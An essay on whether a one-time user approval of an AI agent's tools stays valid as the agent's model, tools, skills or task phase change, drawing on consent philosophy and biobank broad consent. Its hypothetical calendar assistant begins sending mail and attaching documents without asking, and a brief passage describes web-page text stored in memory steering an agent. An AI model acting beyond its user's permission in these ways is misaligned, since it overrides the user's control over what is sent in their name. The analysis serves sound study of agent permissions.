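# Can one up-front approval license an AI agent whose capabilities keep changing?

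## What a user approves, and what can change afterwards

An AI agent is an AI model together with the instructions, memory, skills and tools it uses to act for a user. Agents send mail, edit files and run programs, and most agent products let the user approve or refuse an action before it happens. Few people want to do this for every action, so they approve a tool once, the software stores the approval, and the agent relies on it for weeks or months. The stored approval stays the same even as the company behind the tool updates it, the company behind the model replaces the model, and the agent learns new routines from its own work.

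Whether an earlier approval still counts after an agent changes is partly an engineering problem and partly a much older problem of consent. Biobanks have long asked donors to sign one form for studies that nobody had yet designed, and courts have had to decide what a signature binds people to after circumstances change. When users approve an agent, they actually agree to rather little.

### The agent and its tools

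In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) treat what a user authorises as a model plus its "harness". The harness is everything around the model: its instructions, planning loop, memory, tools, skills, and means of delegating work to other agents. A skill is a reusable procedure, in text or code, that the agent calls up when a task fits it. They include the harness because the model alone does not determine what the agent does. The same model with a different memory may choose a different action, or the same action with a different recipient.

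An agent's parts rarely come from one supplier. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, describes agents whose base model, plugins, memory and sub-agents come from different contributors. So there may be no single party who knows the whole agent has changed, let alone one who could tell the user. One question the report leaves open is when an agent can be certified once and when it needs continuous checking.

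A tool is a function the agent can call. Outside servers offer many of these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for doing so. The application running the agent, known as the client, requests a list of tools from a server, and the server returns a definition for each one. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives the example of a weather tool named `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location". Its input schema, which lists what the tool accepts, has one required field, a piece of text for the city name or zip code. A definition can also include a display title, icons, a schema for the output, and annotations about the tool's behaviour.

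The definition includes neither the code that runs when the agent calls `get_weather` nor a version number. The user can read only what the server's operator has written about the tool. The standard partly addresses this by requiring clients to treat the annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. In its directory of connectors (its word for these links to outside services), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that it cannot verify that developers' tools will work as intended "or that they won't change".

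How much of the label the user sees depends on the product. The specification recommends that applications show which tools the model can use, ask for confirmation, and display a tool's inputs before calling it. Because these are only recommendations, a client can do them well, badly or hardly at all and still comply with the protocol.

### From a yes to a stored grant

Users usually approve an agent's use of an outside service in two steps. They first connect the service, and Anthropic tells them that this lets Claude read and potentially modify whatever their own account there can access. Later, a prompt appears when the agent tries to use a particular tool. According to *Manage approvals and permissions*, the guide to agents in Microsoft's VS Code editor, the user reviews the tool's name and the inputs for that call, then chooses how broadly the approval applies.

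Approval choices look similar across products. Snowflake's *Permission modes*, which covers the data company's agent, describes three: "allow once" runs a single call, "allow for session" skips further prompts for that tool in the current chat, and "always allow" stops prompts for that tool on that machine for good. Only the last two create a grant, meaning a stored permission that later actions rely on. Some standing grants have exceptions. A user of Claude's browser extension can always allow actions on a given site, but under Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* the extension will still ask before it downloads a file or enters sensitive information into a page.

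In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a lasting grant of permission is a line of text in a settings file. When the agent wants to run a project's tests, for example, the prompt displays the command, `npm test`, and offers "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", and "No", sometimes with an option to switch permission modes. The second answer saves an allow rule that applies to every future session in the same code repository. Users can also write rules by hand, including ask rules, which force a prompt, and deny rules, which block the action. The software checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

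In Claude Code, an allow rule for an MCP tool only names the tool, in the form `mcp__<server>__<tool>`. A rule ending in an asterisk matches every tool on the server, which would include tools the server adds later. A saved allow rule cannot restrict an MCP tool's inputs, because Claude Code skips any such rule in a settings file if it has a condition in parentheses. The code editor Zed can save approvals for particular inputs to some of its tools, but according to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, an MCP tool can only be allowed or denied as a whole.

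The user sees one call, with one recipient and one text, but the resulting grant covers the tool under that name with any inputs. Anthropic's Claude Code partly addresses this by offering "don't ask again" only where the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. The user can then see what the rule covers when accepting it, but what the tool's name refers to can still change afterwards.

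### How a tool list changes while the agent is running

Under the Model Context Protocol standard, a server can add, remove or redefine tools at any time. *Subscriptions*, a protocol guide for people who build servers, states, "A server's catalog is not fixed." The server can announce that its list of tools has changed, and the client then requests the list again and continues with the new one.

Since July 2026, the announcement goes only to clients that have opened a listening stream and asked for that kind of notice. The same revision removed protocol-level sessions, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records, so a change "during a session" now means a change while the client is listening. The notice contains only a message type, `notifications/tools/list_changed`, so the client has to compare the old tool list with the new one to identify what changed. The notice goes to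 the client software, which may or may not inform the person who approved the tools.

In an interactive Claude Code session, the client fetches the new list automatically, which Anthropic presents as a convenience because the user doesn't need to reconnect. The client can also fall behind the server. If the listening stream keeps dropping, as streams to some kinds of host commonly do, Claude Code reopens it five times in an hour and then waits about six hours before trying again. Until then, the agent works from the last definitions it fetched, even if the server has since changed them.

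All of this concerns changes to the tool list. If a server's operator rewrites the code behind a tool but keeps its name, description and schema, the list stays the same, so there is no list change to announce.

### Six classes of change

Tools are only one part of an agent. Zhang and Zhang sort the changes that can make an old approval outdated into six classes, illustrated with simple examples below.

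| Class | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The model, instructions, skills or memory that select the agent's actions | The vendor swaps the model for a newer one |
| Capability | What the tools and credentials make possible | A testing tool that ran on the user's own machine starts to report its results to a remote service |
| Delegation | Who does the work | The agent passes half the job to a sub-agent that the user has never seen |
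| Task or phase | The stage the work has reached | A coding agent goes from testing a program to publishing it |
| Trust context | Which outside material steers the agent | A line from a web page ends up in the agent's memory and guides its later work |
| Enforcement | The safeguards around the agent | A second AI model takes over from the user as the reviewer of actions |

A client that monitors only the tool list will miss nearly all of these changes. Of the six classes, capability changes are the most likely to appear in the list, but the list is unreliable even for those. Zhang and Zhang point out that an unchanged definition may call a different remote program, and that a harmless version update can alter the definition without letting the tool do anything new.

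The phase class differs from the others because nothing about the agent has to change. The model, harness and tool list can all stay identical when the agent stops testing code and starts publishing it, but the consequences of its next action change, and so does the difficulty of undoing it. Zhang and Zhang therefore count the stage of the task as part of what the user authorised. One could object that this stretches the idea of "change" too far, since a person who approves a publishing tool presumably expects some publishing. But that depends on what the person thought they were approving, which a stored line of text with the tool's name in it doesn't record.

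Trust context depends on what the agent keeps. A web page that an agent reads to answer one question affects only that answer, unless the agent stores a sentence from the page as a rule for next time. Whoever wrote the page then has a small influence on how the agent uses the permissions the user gave it.

The way an approval is enforced can change after the user gives it. Claude Code, for example, used to start in a mode that stopped for the user's approval before most actions with side effects. From version 2.1.283, Anthropic made "auto mode" the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic shows a notice the first time this happens, and people who had chosen another starting mode in their own settings keep it unless they agree to switch. But a user may have permanently allowed one tool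 because they expected to read the approval prompts for the actions around it. In auto mode, the wording of that permission stays the same even though the user no longer reviews those other actions.

The classes overlap. For example, a skill that an agent distils from an outsider's email belongs under both control state and trust context. Not every change calls for a new approval. Zhang and Zhang ask whether the part that changed can influence a protected action under the existing grant. A protected action is one with outside effects that the software is supposed to control. Some changes reduce the permission an agent needs, as when a check that used to go over the network now runs locally. When the user gives the grant, their remedy fixes which changes will leave it valid and the limit its effects can never exceed. They have not measured how often real grants become outdated, so the table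 is best read as a checklist of where to look.

### The calendar assistant

For example, an office worker might set up an assistant to read their calendar, write a weekly report and mail it to colleagues. An MCP server called `office` supplies two tools. `read_calendar` returns appointments. `mail_report` has the description "Mail a report to a colleague" and accepts a recipient, a text, an optional attachment, and a choice between saving a draft and sending. At the first permission prompt, the worker checks the recipient and the text, finds both fine, and picks "always allow". The software saves a rule named `mcp__office__mail_report`. Four things happen over the following months.

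(a) The mail tool's server used to reject any address outside the company, and now it delivers to any address. The operator might have announced the change by rewriting the tool's description, or might only have deleted the check from the code, which would leave the definition the same as the one the user saw on the first day.

(b) The vendor replaces the model, but the tools, the rule and the assistant's memory stay the same. The new model may select different information for a weekly report, such as the medical appointment that the old model left out.

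(c) The assistant learns a skill. After the user has added a file to a report by hand a few times, the assistant stores a procedure that finds related documents and attaches them. The attachment field was there from the start, so in a sense the user approved it, but the assistant had never filled it in.

(d) The assistant moves from drafting reports to sending them, although neither the assistant nor the tool has changed. For the first month, it saves each report as a draft, and the user reads it and presses send. After enough drafts have gone out without a correction, the assistant starts sending the reports itself.

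Something close to (d) has already happened in a released product. Anthropic's documentation once described Claude's Gmail connector as read-only, unable to create or send mail. By August 2026, Claude could send mail, according to Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026). Claude asks before sending each message by default, except in auto mode. The connector has separate tools for creating a draft and sending a message, so a rule that names only the drafting tool does not match the sending tool, but a rule for the whole server would match both. Other permission systems do not separate drafting from sending. For example, one of the permissions that Google recommends for Gmail add-ons covers both managing drafts and sending mail.

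In all four cases the saved rule still matches because the server and the tool have the same names. The call therefore goes through without a prompt, unless the software also compares the tool with what the user originally saw or something else blocks the call. But a matching rule doesn't establish that the user allowed the action. The user gave one approval, to a tool with a certain name and description, while a certain model was using it to save drafts for colleagues. The assistant now mails a report to an outside address, mails one that a different model composed, attaches documents, and sends without anyone reading the draft. Which of these actions the user allowed depends on whether the first approval was valid and what it covered.

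## What makes an approval a valid permission, and what it covers

Consent changes what other people may do. A neighbour who takes a car without asking wrongs its owner, but the same drive with the owner's consent would not. Philosophers call this permissive consent, and Dougherty's encyclopedia entry *Consent* defines it by its effect of releasing people from duties. The owner still keeps her right. Manson's handbook chapter *The Scope of Consent* describes consent as a limited exception to a right, made for particular people and acts, so an owner who lends out her car can still forbid everyone to use her catapult.

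The office worker who chooses "always allow" for the calendar assistant makes an exception of this sort. Other people may not ordinarily read the worker's calendar or send mail in the worker's name, but the assistant may now do some of that. It is odd to think of an AI model as having duties, so the exception is easiest to understand as one for the companies that build and run the assistant and its tools.

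People can only make exceptions to rights they have. Chadha (2021), in *Conditional Consent*, imagines Penelope, who owns a car and wrongly believes that she also owns a pen. She tells someone he may use both. This doesn't give him permission to use the pen, because it belongs to someone else. The worker's calendar probably holds clients' names and some of the employer's plans. The worker may have no authority to let that information leave the company, whichever button they press.

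### When an approval is valid

Consent gives permission only if it is valid, which usually requires that the person giving it is informed, free and competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out these conditions for medicine.

No one who gives consent is told everything. Courts have used three standards for what a patient must be told: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would find relevant given their own values. Under the reasonable-patient standard, a tool's approval prompt should tell the worker whether reports can leave the company, but it need not name the tool's programming language.

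A patient can be told something without understanding it. Some philosophers count a patient's consent as valid if the doctor gave them a fair chance to understand, even if they didn't take it. Others hold that nobody can authorise what they have not understood. Consent is also invalid if the doctor concealed a side effect, but not if the side effect was still unknown to science. By the same reasoning, a user can validly approve a tool with a bug that nobody has found.

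Whether an approval is given freely depends mostly on what happens to people who refuse. Dougherty argues in *Why does duress undermine consent?* that consent is normally invalid when a person gives it because someone has attached a penalty to refusing. A manager who threatens to give staff worse reviews if they turn off the assistant is imposing such a penalty, while a tool that doesn't run without approval is not.

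Competence depends on the decision. Manson requires the person to understand that they have the power to permit, what they are doing when they use it, and something about the act and who will perform it. Someone with dementia may be competent to let a neighbour into the house but not to consent to major surgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia extends this sliding scale to all three conditions, which become stricter as the risk rises or the intervention becomes more private. To consent to a blood draw, a patient only has to hold out an arm. Likewise, approving a weather lookup should require less from the user than approving a tool that sends mail in their name.

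### Permission is different from a safety check

An approval prompt gives the user two jobs, checking a request against criteria and giving permission. Manson's comparison with building permits helps to separate them. An official who approves a new house must check whether the plans meet the rules on location and materials, and the decision isn't simply up to the official. Someone who lends out a camera has no criteria to apply, so she can say yes on a whim, or to impress her boss, and the borrower still has her permission.

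The user of an agent has two roles. They own their calendar, for example, so they can permit the assistant to do more or less anything with it. They are also the last person to see a tool call before it runs, so they are supposed to notice a wrong address or a malicious tool.

An approval can give valid permission without catching a safety problem. If the worker freely and knowingly approves a mail tool whose server has a security hole, the assistant has permission to mail the report, even though the approval did nothing to find the hole. A check can also catch problems without giving permission. The model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode may well be better than a tired person at catching a dangerous command, but that doesn't give it authority to waive the user's rights. Any permission the agent has for those actions comes from something the user agreed to, such as auto mode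 itself.

Medical ethics gives both reasons for asking patients' permission: to protect them from harm and to respect their authority over their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of research on anonymised health records, where the main danger is a data breach. Few patients can judge that risk reliably, so asking them may protect them very little, and good security and good law would protect them more. Most users are no better able to judge a tool server. When a user misses an attack, the approval has failed as a check, but it may still have been a valid permission for what the user thought was happening. Conversely, a clean security audit of an updated tool doesn't establish that the user permitted what the update does.

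### Three complaints about an old approval

According to Chadha, an action has a person's morally valid consent only if the person performed an act of consent, that act was valid, and the action falls within the scope of that consent. Whether a reflexive click counts as an act of consent is a separate dispute. Even if the worker's click did count, someone who objects to the assistant's new behaviour could mean any of three things.

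(i) *The new action was never in scope.* Consent to surgery on an ear does not permit surgery on a leg, and approval to send reports to colleagues might not cover sending them to strangers. The old permission still holds for what it covered, and only the new action needs approval.

(ii) *The action is in scope, but the user knew too little for the approval to be valid.* This complaint is broader, because an invalid approval permits nothing. It would mean that even the first report to a colleague went out without permission.

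(iii) *The approval still holds, but it would be wise to ask again.* In *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, Ichikawa (2022) describes someone asking him if they can have a few friends over in his back yard while he is away. He nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out the words. Ichikawa thinks he has consented, but the other person can't be sure of that and so ought to check. Going ahead without checking is careless with his property rights but does not violate them. *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* defends a similar duty between sexual partners to take adequate measures to find out whether the other person is willing. People can accept that duty whether they think consent is a state of mind or a kind of behaviour.

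A change in an agent usually doesn't make the user's earlier consent uninformed. The worker's beliefs about the mail tool were true on the day they approved it, and a later update doesn't change that. Manson notes that people can regret a consent once they learn what it led to without making it invalid.

The exception is a company that had already planned the change and kept quiet. Dougherty's *Deception and Consent* distinguishes two explanations of why deception invalidates consent. On a "duty-first" view, consent fails because the company misled the user or withheld what it should have disclosed. On an "awareness-first" view, consent fails because the user was unaware of something they needed to know, so an innocent misunderstanding can invalidate it just as a lie can. The awareness-first view is riskier for software companies, because a worker's false belief that the tool would never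 change might be enough to invalidate the approval, even if nobody caused that belief.

Users can also make an approval conditional on whether something changes. Chadha gives the example of a woman who tells a man, in effect, "If you visit your mother on Wednesday, I consent to your entering my apartment on Friday." She may have no right to demand the visit, but she can still make her consent depend on it. If he doesn't go, she has not consented to anything. Similarly, the worker has no right that the vendor keep an old model running, but could say that the assistant may mail reports only while that model is in use. The whole approval would then lapse when the model is replaced. If the worker had instead limited the scope of the approval, for instance to reports sent to colleagues, a report to a stranger would fall outside it and the rest would survive.

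### What fixes the scope

If most complaints about changed agents are really about scope, much depends on what a given approval covers. *The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) compares three accounts of how to determine this.

On the intentions account, consent covers whatever the consenter intends to permit. The argument for this account is based on autonomy, since controlling whether we consent has little value unless we also control what we consent to. The chapter *The Permissive Intention Principle* treats such an intention as dividing all possible actions into those the person means to permit and those they don't. Defenders of this approach think the attitude alone is enough for consent. Alexander, Hurd and Westen argue in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* that it changes what is permissible even if nobody hears about it.

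The communication account adds a second requirement, that the other party correctly understands what the consenter means to permit. Consent is supposed to control other people's behaviour, which it can't do if they don't know about it. Dougherty objects that a note telling a friend "you can borrow my car" gives permission before the friend has read it. Bromwich (2023), in a review also titled *The Scope of Consent*, disagrees, arguing that if the note has fallen behind a shelf, the friend has no good reason to think the car is available and could not justify taking it. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, argues that philosophers have concentrated too much on autonomy and neglected the value of mutual understanding.

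On Dougherty's own account, what consent covers depends on the evidence of what the person meant. Under the Due Diligence Principle, an action is in scope if the person has consented and not withdrawn consent, and the evidence sufficiently supports the view that they meant it to apply to that action. Both the evidence the other party has and the evidence they would have after making the inquiries they ought to make must meet this standard. The evidence can include conventions, earlier conversations and knowledge of the person, as long as both sides must reasonably accept that it is relevant. How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. The account is based on the idea that people can point to consent when they have to justify their actions to whoever gave it.

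Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates the difference with a woman who lends a friend her summer home and says, "Please, bring your dog!" She has a Golden Retriever in mind, but the friend's dog is a Labrador. Most people would think the Labrador is welcome, even if she privately meant to keep Labradors out, because her words plainly cover it. The intentions account and the communication account both struggle here, since both require her to have intended to permit the dog that came. Similarly, Manson (2016), in *Permissive consent*, describes a woman who tells her boss to come and ride her vintage motorcycle, but only because she believes it won't start. It does start, and it is hard to see how the boss wrongs her by riding it.

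Ichikawa objects that Dougherty's evidential account turns evidence about consent into part of the consent itself. When a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, the doctor should make sure the patient really is consenting. But on Dougherty's principle, the patient has not consented until the doctor learns enough, even if the patient does nothing more in the meantime. Ichikawa also points out that a foreign-trained doctor in a xenophobic town would have to ask every patient whether they minded where the doctor had trained, since otherwise the treatment would count as assault even on patients who didn't mind.

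Woodard worries about how much control people have over their consent. Dougherty holds that nobody can consent by accident, yet allows a person's consent to cover more than they intended, and Woodard sees no good explanation for treating the two differently. She also finds many of the book's cases too contrived to give her clear intuitions. Bromwich thinks Dougherty's principle explains little by itself, because it doesn't settle which evidence people must reasonably accept or how much investigation is enough. Dougherty concedes that the principle relies heavily on the idea of reasonableness.

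For AI agents, Ichikawa's objection seems the most important. A company that failed to check with the user when it should have has made a different mistake from one that acted without permission, and Dougherty's principle makes it hard to tell the two apart.

Manson's own account combines intentions with background norms. Consent covers the otherwise prohibited actions that a person has the power to permit and intends to permit. A patient who lets a nurse take blood has to know that someone is going to puncture her skin. If she doesn't know that the syringe was made in Scotland, she can't have intended to permit a Scottish syringe, but she has still permitted it, because no norm forbids using Scottish things. She can leave everything else to shared understanding, just as a customer who asks for five red apples doesn't have to add that he doesn't want them thrown at him.

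The patient can also rule out the Scottish syringe by telling the nurse that she has a phobia of Scottish objects. Suppose she could easily have mentioned the phobia but kept quiet, and the nurse uses the syringe. People who think consent is purely mental will say that the nurse wrongs her but isn't to blame, while those who think consent requires an outward act will say that the nurse doesn't wrong her at all. Manson leaves that dispute open.

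### The calendar assistant again

Whether the approval covers each of the four changes depends partly on what the worker had in mind. Suppose the worker imagined that the reports would be about work meetings and go to colleagues, expected to press send personally, and never thought about attachments or models.

| Change | Intentions | Communication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A report goes to an outside address | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
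| (b) The new model writes an ordinary report | Probably in scope | Probably in scope | In scope |
| (b) The new model includes a medical appointment | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| (c) The assistant attaches documents | Out of scope | Out of scope | Depends on the document |
| (d) The assistant sends without a draft | Out of scope | Out of scope | Arguable |

The columns for intentions and communication match here. The communication account requires the same intention and also requires that someone understand it, so it never permits more than the intentions account. It would permit less if, for example, the worker had secretly hoped all along that the assistant would write to clients too.

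In (a), the tool's description said "Mail a report to a colleague", which is good evidence of what the worker agreed to. If the operator has since changed "a colleague" to "anyone", the new wording is evidence of what the tool does now, but it is little evidence of what the worker meant months ago.

The model swap in (b) raises the question of whom or what the worker approved. Dougherty discusses a woman who agrees to sleep with an impostor because she thinks he is the actor Robert Redford. She intends to sleep with the man in front of her and also with Redford, and philosophers have to work out which intention matters. The worker likewise meant to let "my assistant" mail reports, and perhaps also "this model", the only one they had seen. Manson's account offers a way to choose between these intentions. No ordinary norm governs which model summarises a meeting, so the swap is like the Scottish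 syringe unless the worker has said that the choice of model matters. Telling colleagues about someone's medical appointment does breach a norm, whichever model writes the report, and the worker never meant to permit it.

After weeks of adding files by hand, the worker might come to be quite happy for the assistant to do it. On the intentions account, Alexander and colleagues could count that change of attitude as consent, even with no click or message. The software can't detect the change, but it does have a record of the files the worker added. On the evidential account, that record gives some support for letting the assistant attach files, though much more for another meeting agenda than for a salary spreadsheet. Even for agendas the support is limited, since people who choose files themselves may want to keep doing so.

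The accounts disagree most over (d). The tool's description reads "Mail", and its listed options included sending from the start. The approval arguably covers sending on its public meaning, much as the invitation covers the Labrador. But the worker spent a month reading drafts before sending them, which suggests they wanted to check each one before it went out. A sent email is also hard to take back, and asking takes only a few seconds, so a diligent company would ask.

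The worker had less chance to object than Manson's silent patient, who had every chance to mention her phobia, so the company would have a weaker case for saying the worker should have spoken up. The saved rule had no place for "drafts only", and although the worker could have told the assistant in the chat, few people think to forbid something that has never happened. The philosophical disagreement may make little practical difference to whoever designs the prompt, because the assistant should have asked before sending the first email in either case. If sending was in scope, skipping the question was careless, and if it wasn't, the assistant sent the worker's mail without permission.

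### The argument against approving once

Cases like these suggest a general argument against approving an agent once and leaving it at that:

1. An approval permits only the actions in its scope.
2. Its scope extends only to what the user could grasp when giving it.
3. New capabilities let the agent take actions beyond what the user could grasp then.
4. So the approval does not permit those actions.

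Premise 1 is close to true by definition, but the conclusion matters only for actions that would wrong the user without consent. Many actions need nobody's permission. If the assistant learns to keep its own notes in better order, for example, the old approval doesn't cover this and doesn't have to.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, in which "grasp" is ambiguous. If the user has to grasp each action in detail, the premise is false, and not only for AI. Someone can validly lend a camera without knowing which pictures the borrower will take. Manson calls consent "open-but-bounded", meaning that it permits an indefinite number of actions of a limited kind.

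The premise is much more plausible if the user only has to grasp the *kind* of action. Manson requires something like this, since the patient must know that the nurse will puncture her skin. Dougherty's account would usually give the same result, because there is rarely good evidence that someone meant to permit a kind of action they couldn't conceive of at the time. But the premise can still lead us to confuse an approval's scope with its validity. If a person agrees to something they barely understand, the problem is that they were poorly informed, which doesn't mean that they agreed to less.

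On this looser reading, premise 3 is true of only some new capabilities. A mail tool that starts delivering faster still does the same kind of thing, but one that starts delivering to strangers does not. The premise also leaves out cases that should worry the user just as much. Cases (c) and (d) involve no new capability, since the tool had the attachment field and the send option from the first day, but the worker may not have permitted either. So the argument succeeds against (a), but it does not rule out every one-time approval, and it misses some actions that exceed an approval.

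*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) makes a related argument about companies that train AI models on personal data, and describes three problems with consent. The "scope problem" is that people can't foresee what a model will generate from their data. The "temporality problem" is that consent has no clear end, because the data's influence stays in the model and is very hard to remove. The "autonomy trap" is that consenting now can narrow a person's choices later, as when someone shares their financial history and a lender's algorithm uses it to limit their credit.

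Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a voice actor who records for audiobooks and whose imitated voice could then make political endorsements. The actor never permitted the endorsements, because the permission was for audiobooks, and that would be true even if the actor had foreseen them. Pistilli and Trevelin go further and argue that informed consent becomes impossible because the possible outputs are endless. But a camera can also take endlessly many different pictures, and its owner can still give informed consent to lending it. Their argument is stronger where the *kinds* of output are unforeseeable, which may often be true of a cloned voice.

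The temporality problem is milder for agents. A user can delete a saved rule from a settings file, which stops future reports but can't recall those already sent. Pistilli and Trevelin also describe "consent decay", in which the link between the original consent and later uses weakens and the consent becomes less valid. For an agent, it would be more accurate to say that the approval remains as valid as it was but covers a shrinking share of what the agent does. The autonomy trap carries over fairly well. The assistant started sending reports by itself because the worker had approved so many drafts without correcting them, so by using the assistant as intended, the worker lost the chance to read each report before it was sent.

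None of this covers a user who knowingly approves unknown future features. The worker might have said, "Mail my reports, and use whatever features the tool gets later." They would then have agreed to changes they knew they couldn't predict, much as biobank donors do when they give broad consent to future research.

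## Whether consent to unknown future uses can be informed

A biobank stores blood, tissue and health records for researchers to use in many studies. UK Biobank, for example, set out to recruit 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 and to collect information about their health and habits for as long as they take part. Donors typically sign one consent form when they join. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, point out that a biobank's samples may go into dozens or hundreds of new projects a year, and that donors join before anyone has planned most of those projects.

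Medical researchers traditionally asked for consent to one study at a time. A volunteer for a treadmill study would hear about the risk of injury, and of infection if the study involved a biopsy, before agreeing or refusing. Biobanks can't easily do the same. Donors move house or die, and if those who refuse differ from those who agree, the results become biased. Donors who get too many requests may also stop reading them. But a biobank that asks only once has to ask before it knows what the research will be. *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of developments that nobody expected: the value of sequencing every donor's whole genome, and drug companies' investment in research that began with public money.

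The office worker who tells the calendar assistant, "Mail my reports, and use whatever features the tool gets later," has the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Specific, broad and blanket consent

Specific consent covers one study, so researchers must ask the donor again before starting another. Blanket consent covers any research. In *Should donors be allowed to give broad consent to future biobank research?*, Hansson, Helgesson and colleagues (2006) place broad consent between the two. The donor agrees once to a described range of future research whose details are still unknown, and the biobank can then use the sample for any study within that range without asking again.

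Manson (2019) stresses in *The ethics of biobanking* that broad consent permits a restricted set of actions by a restricted set of people. Critics sometimes attack it as if it were blanket consent, and Manson wonders whether the debate would have gone differently if it had been called "restricted consent".

Agent software offers all three kinds of consent. "Allow once" is specific consent to one call. A Claude Code rule that allows every tool on a server, including tools added later, is close to blanket consent for that server. The worker's sentence is harder to classify. If "mail my reports" limits the second half of the sentence, the worker has given broad consent to new ways of mailing reports. If it doesn't, they have also agreed to a later feature that publishes the reports on a website.

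### The case for asking once

Manson's point that consent is open but bounded, as when someone lends a camera, also applies to specific consent. He adds that consent to research usually covers people in a certain role, not named individuals. If a researcher leaves a study and the hospital hires another, nobody thinks the patients have to consent again. On this argument, broad consent differs from specific consent only in degree, so unknown details alone can't make broad consent uninformed.

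Sheehan and colleagues argue that a broad choice can be just as autonomous as a narrow one, because people often choose to let someone else choose. Someone who asks a friend to order for them at a restaurant needs to know how the friend is likely to decide, for example whether he will remember their nut allergy, but not what is on the menu. A donor who delegates decisions to a biobank needs to know its aims, its values and how it makes decisions, which the biobank can explain on the day the donor signs. Sheehan and colleagues call insisting on details of each study "the fallacy of specific consent".

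They also compare joining a biobank with getting married: "Marriage involves a commitment to an uncertain future." The comparison is good evidence that people can bind themselves autonomously without knowing what will happen to them, but weaker evidence about permission, because a wedding doesn't authorise either spouse to do whatever the marriage later seems to call for. A husband who wants to sell his wife's car still has to ask her. Spouses also see each other most days and can object, whereas a donor may hear nothing from the biobank for years.

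Another defence is that donors agree to let an institution decide, under certain rules, which studies may use their samples, rather than consenting to the studies themselves. Boers, van Delden and Bredenoord (2015) state this view in their title, *Broad Consent Is Consent for Governance*. *Better governance starts with better words*, which concerns research on human tissue, also treats such consent as a fundamentally different decision from joining a particular trial, and concludes that it relies on sound governance.

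Sheehan and colleagues say such governance should include a protocol in which researchers state the general purpose of the collection and how they will use and store the data. A body that includes independent experts, patient representatives and members of the public should then apply the protocol to each new proposal. This body should also keep donors informed as the research develops, and it may ask them to consent again in special circumstances, such as a change in policy or in who can access the data. Donors can refuse to join and can later withdraw, but they can't design the research.

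Mikkelsen and colleagues also argue that once the blood is in the freezer, the physical danger to the donor is over. The main remaining danger is that someone leaks or steals personal information, and this depends far more on how well the biobank guards its data than on whether a given study is about asthma or cancer. Donors may therefore learn more about their risks from a form that describes the biobank than from a separate form for every study.

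### The case against

In *Broadening consent* (2009), the medical ethicist Bjørn Hofmann argues that four arguments for broad consent are flawed: the benefits are high, the risks are low, it respects autonomy, and it fits current practice. He also thinks that the usual conditions for broad consent are either so strict that no research could meet them or too weak to deal with the important problems. The condition that biobanks handle information safely could fail in either way. If "safely" means that a leak is impossible, no biobank qualifies, but if it means reasonable care, the condition doesn't help a donor who objects to the purpose of the research. Hofmann worries that a signed form can hide such problems and eventually damage trust in research, but he doesn't conclude that people can't authorise future research.

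Hofmann (2024), in *From consent to authorization*, argues that broad consent isn't consent, because a biobank donor can't understand uses that nobody can yet describe. He prefers "conditioned authorization", building on a proposal by the Icelandic philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason. It would specify who owns and can access the material, the likely risks and benefits, how the biobank may link the material to other information, the conditions for starting new research, and what happens if someone breaks the terms.

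This dispute is partly about words. Hofmann admits that his authorisation closely resembles broad consent, and Manson thinks that arguments over whether broad consent counts as "informed" soon stall because people have different intuitions about the term. But the clause on broken terms does add something substantive. Under the standard defence, donors learn who will make decisions for them but learn less about what they can do if those people decide badly.

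A different objection is that donors' lives change. Imagine a healthy 25-year-old who gives blood and lets researchers see her present and future medical records. Her records contain nothing embarrassing, so she seems to risk very little. Ten years later they include treatment for addiction and a report of domestic violence. She might well refuse if someone asked her now, but nobody asks, and she has probably forgotten agreeing. She has a right to withdraw, but she has to remember that herself. A time limit on access to future records, perhaps five years, would at least require the biobank to ask her again.

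In one respect, this objection is about duration more than information. The biobank could have warned her at 25 that future records may contain sensitive diagnoses, and she could have understood the warning but still been unable to judge how much this would bother her later. The objection therefore counts against permissions with no end date, even when the person fully understood the range of uses.

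Research methods change too. Mikkelsen and colleagues imagine a woman who agrees to cancer research on the assumption that it won't involve cloning human tissue, which she opposes. Cloning later becomes important in some cancer research. The biobank has a record that she said yes to cancer research, but not why, so it sends her sample to the cloning study. Mikkelsen and colleagues use the example against schemes that let donors choose among categories of research, but it works just as well against one broad consent. When the calendar assistant moved from drafts to sent mail, its saved rule likewise recorded the approval but not the reasons for it.

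### Broad but deep

Mikkelsen and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still think broad consent is the best model, provided it is also "deep". They judge models of consent by whether people learn the relevant risks, can assess the research against their own values, and stay protected for as long as they take part. Ordinary broad consent does well on the first criterion but badly on the other two.

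Under the proposal to make consent deep, the biobank or an ethics board would check every new study against what donors agreed to. This check has to be separate from the usual ethical review, since a study can be safe, valuable and well designed but still fall outside the consent. Reviewers can only do this if the original form states the core values that will guide decisions and names any kinds of research it excludes, because a form that mentions only "health research" would give them almost no criteria to apply.

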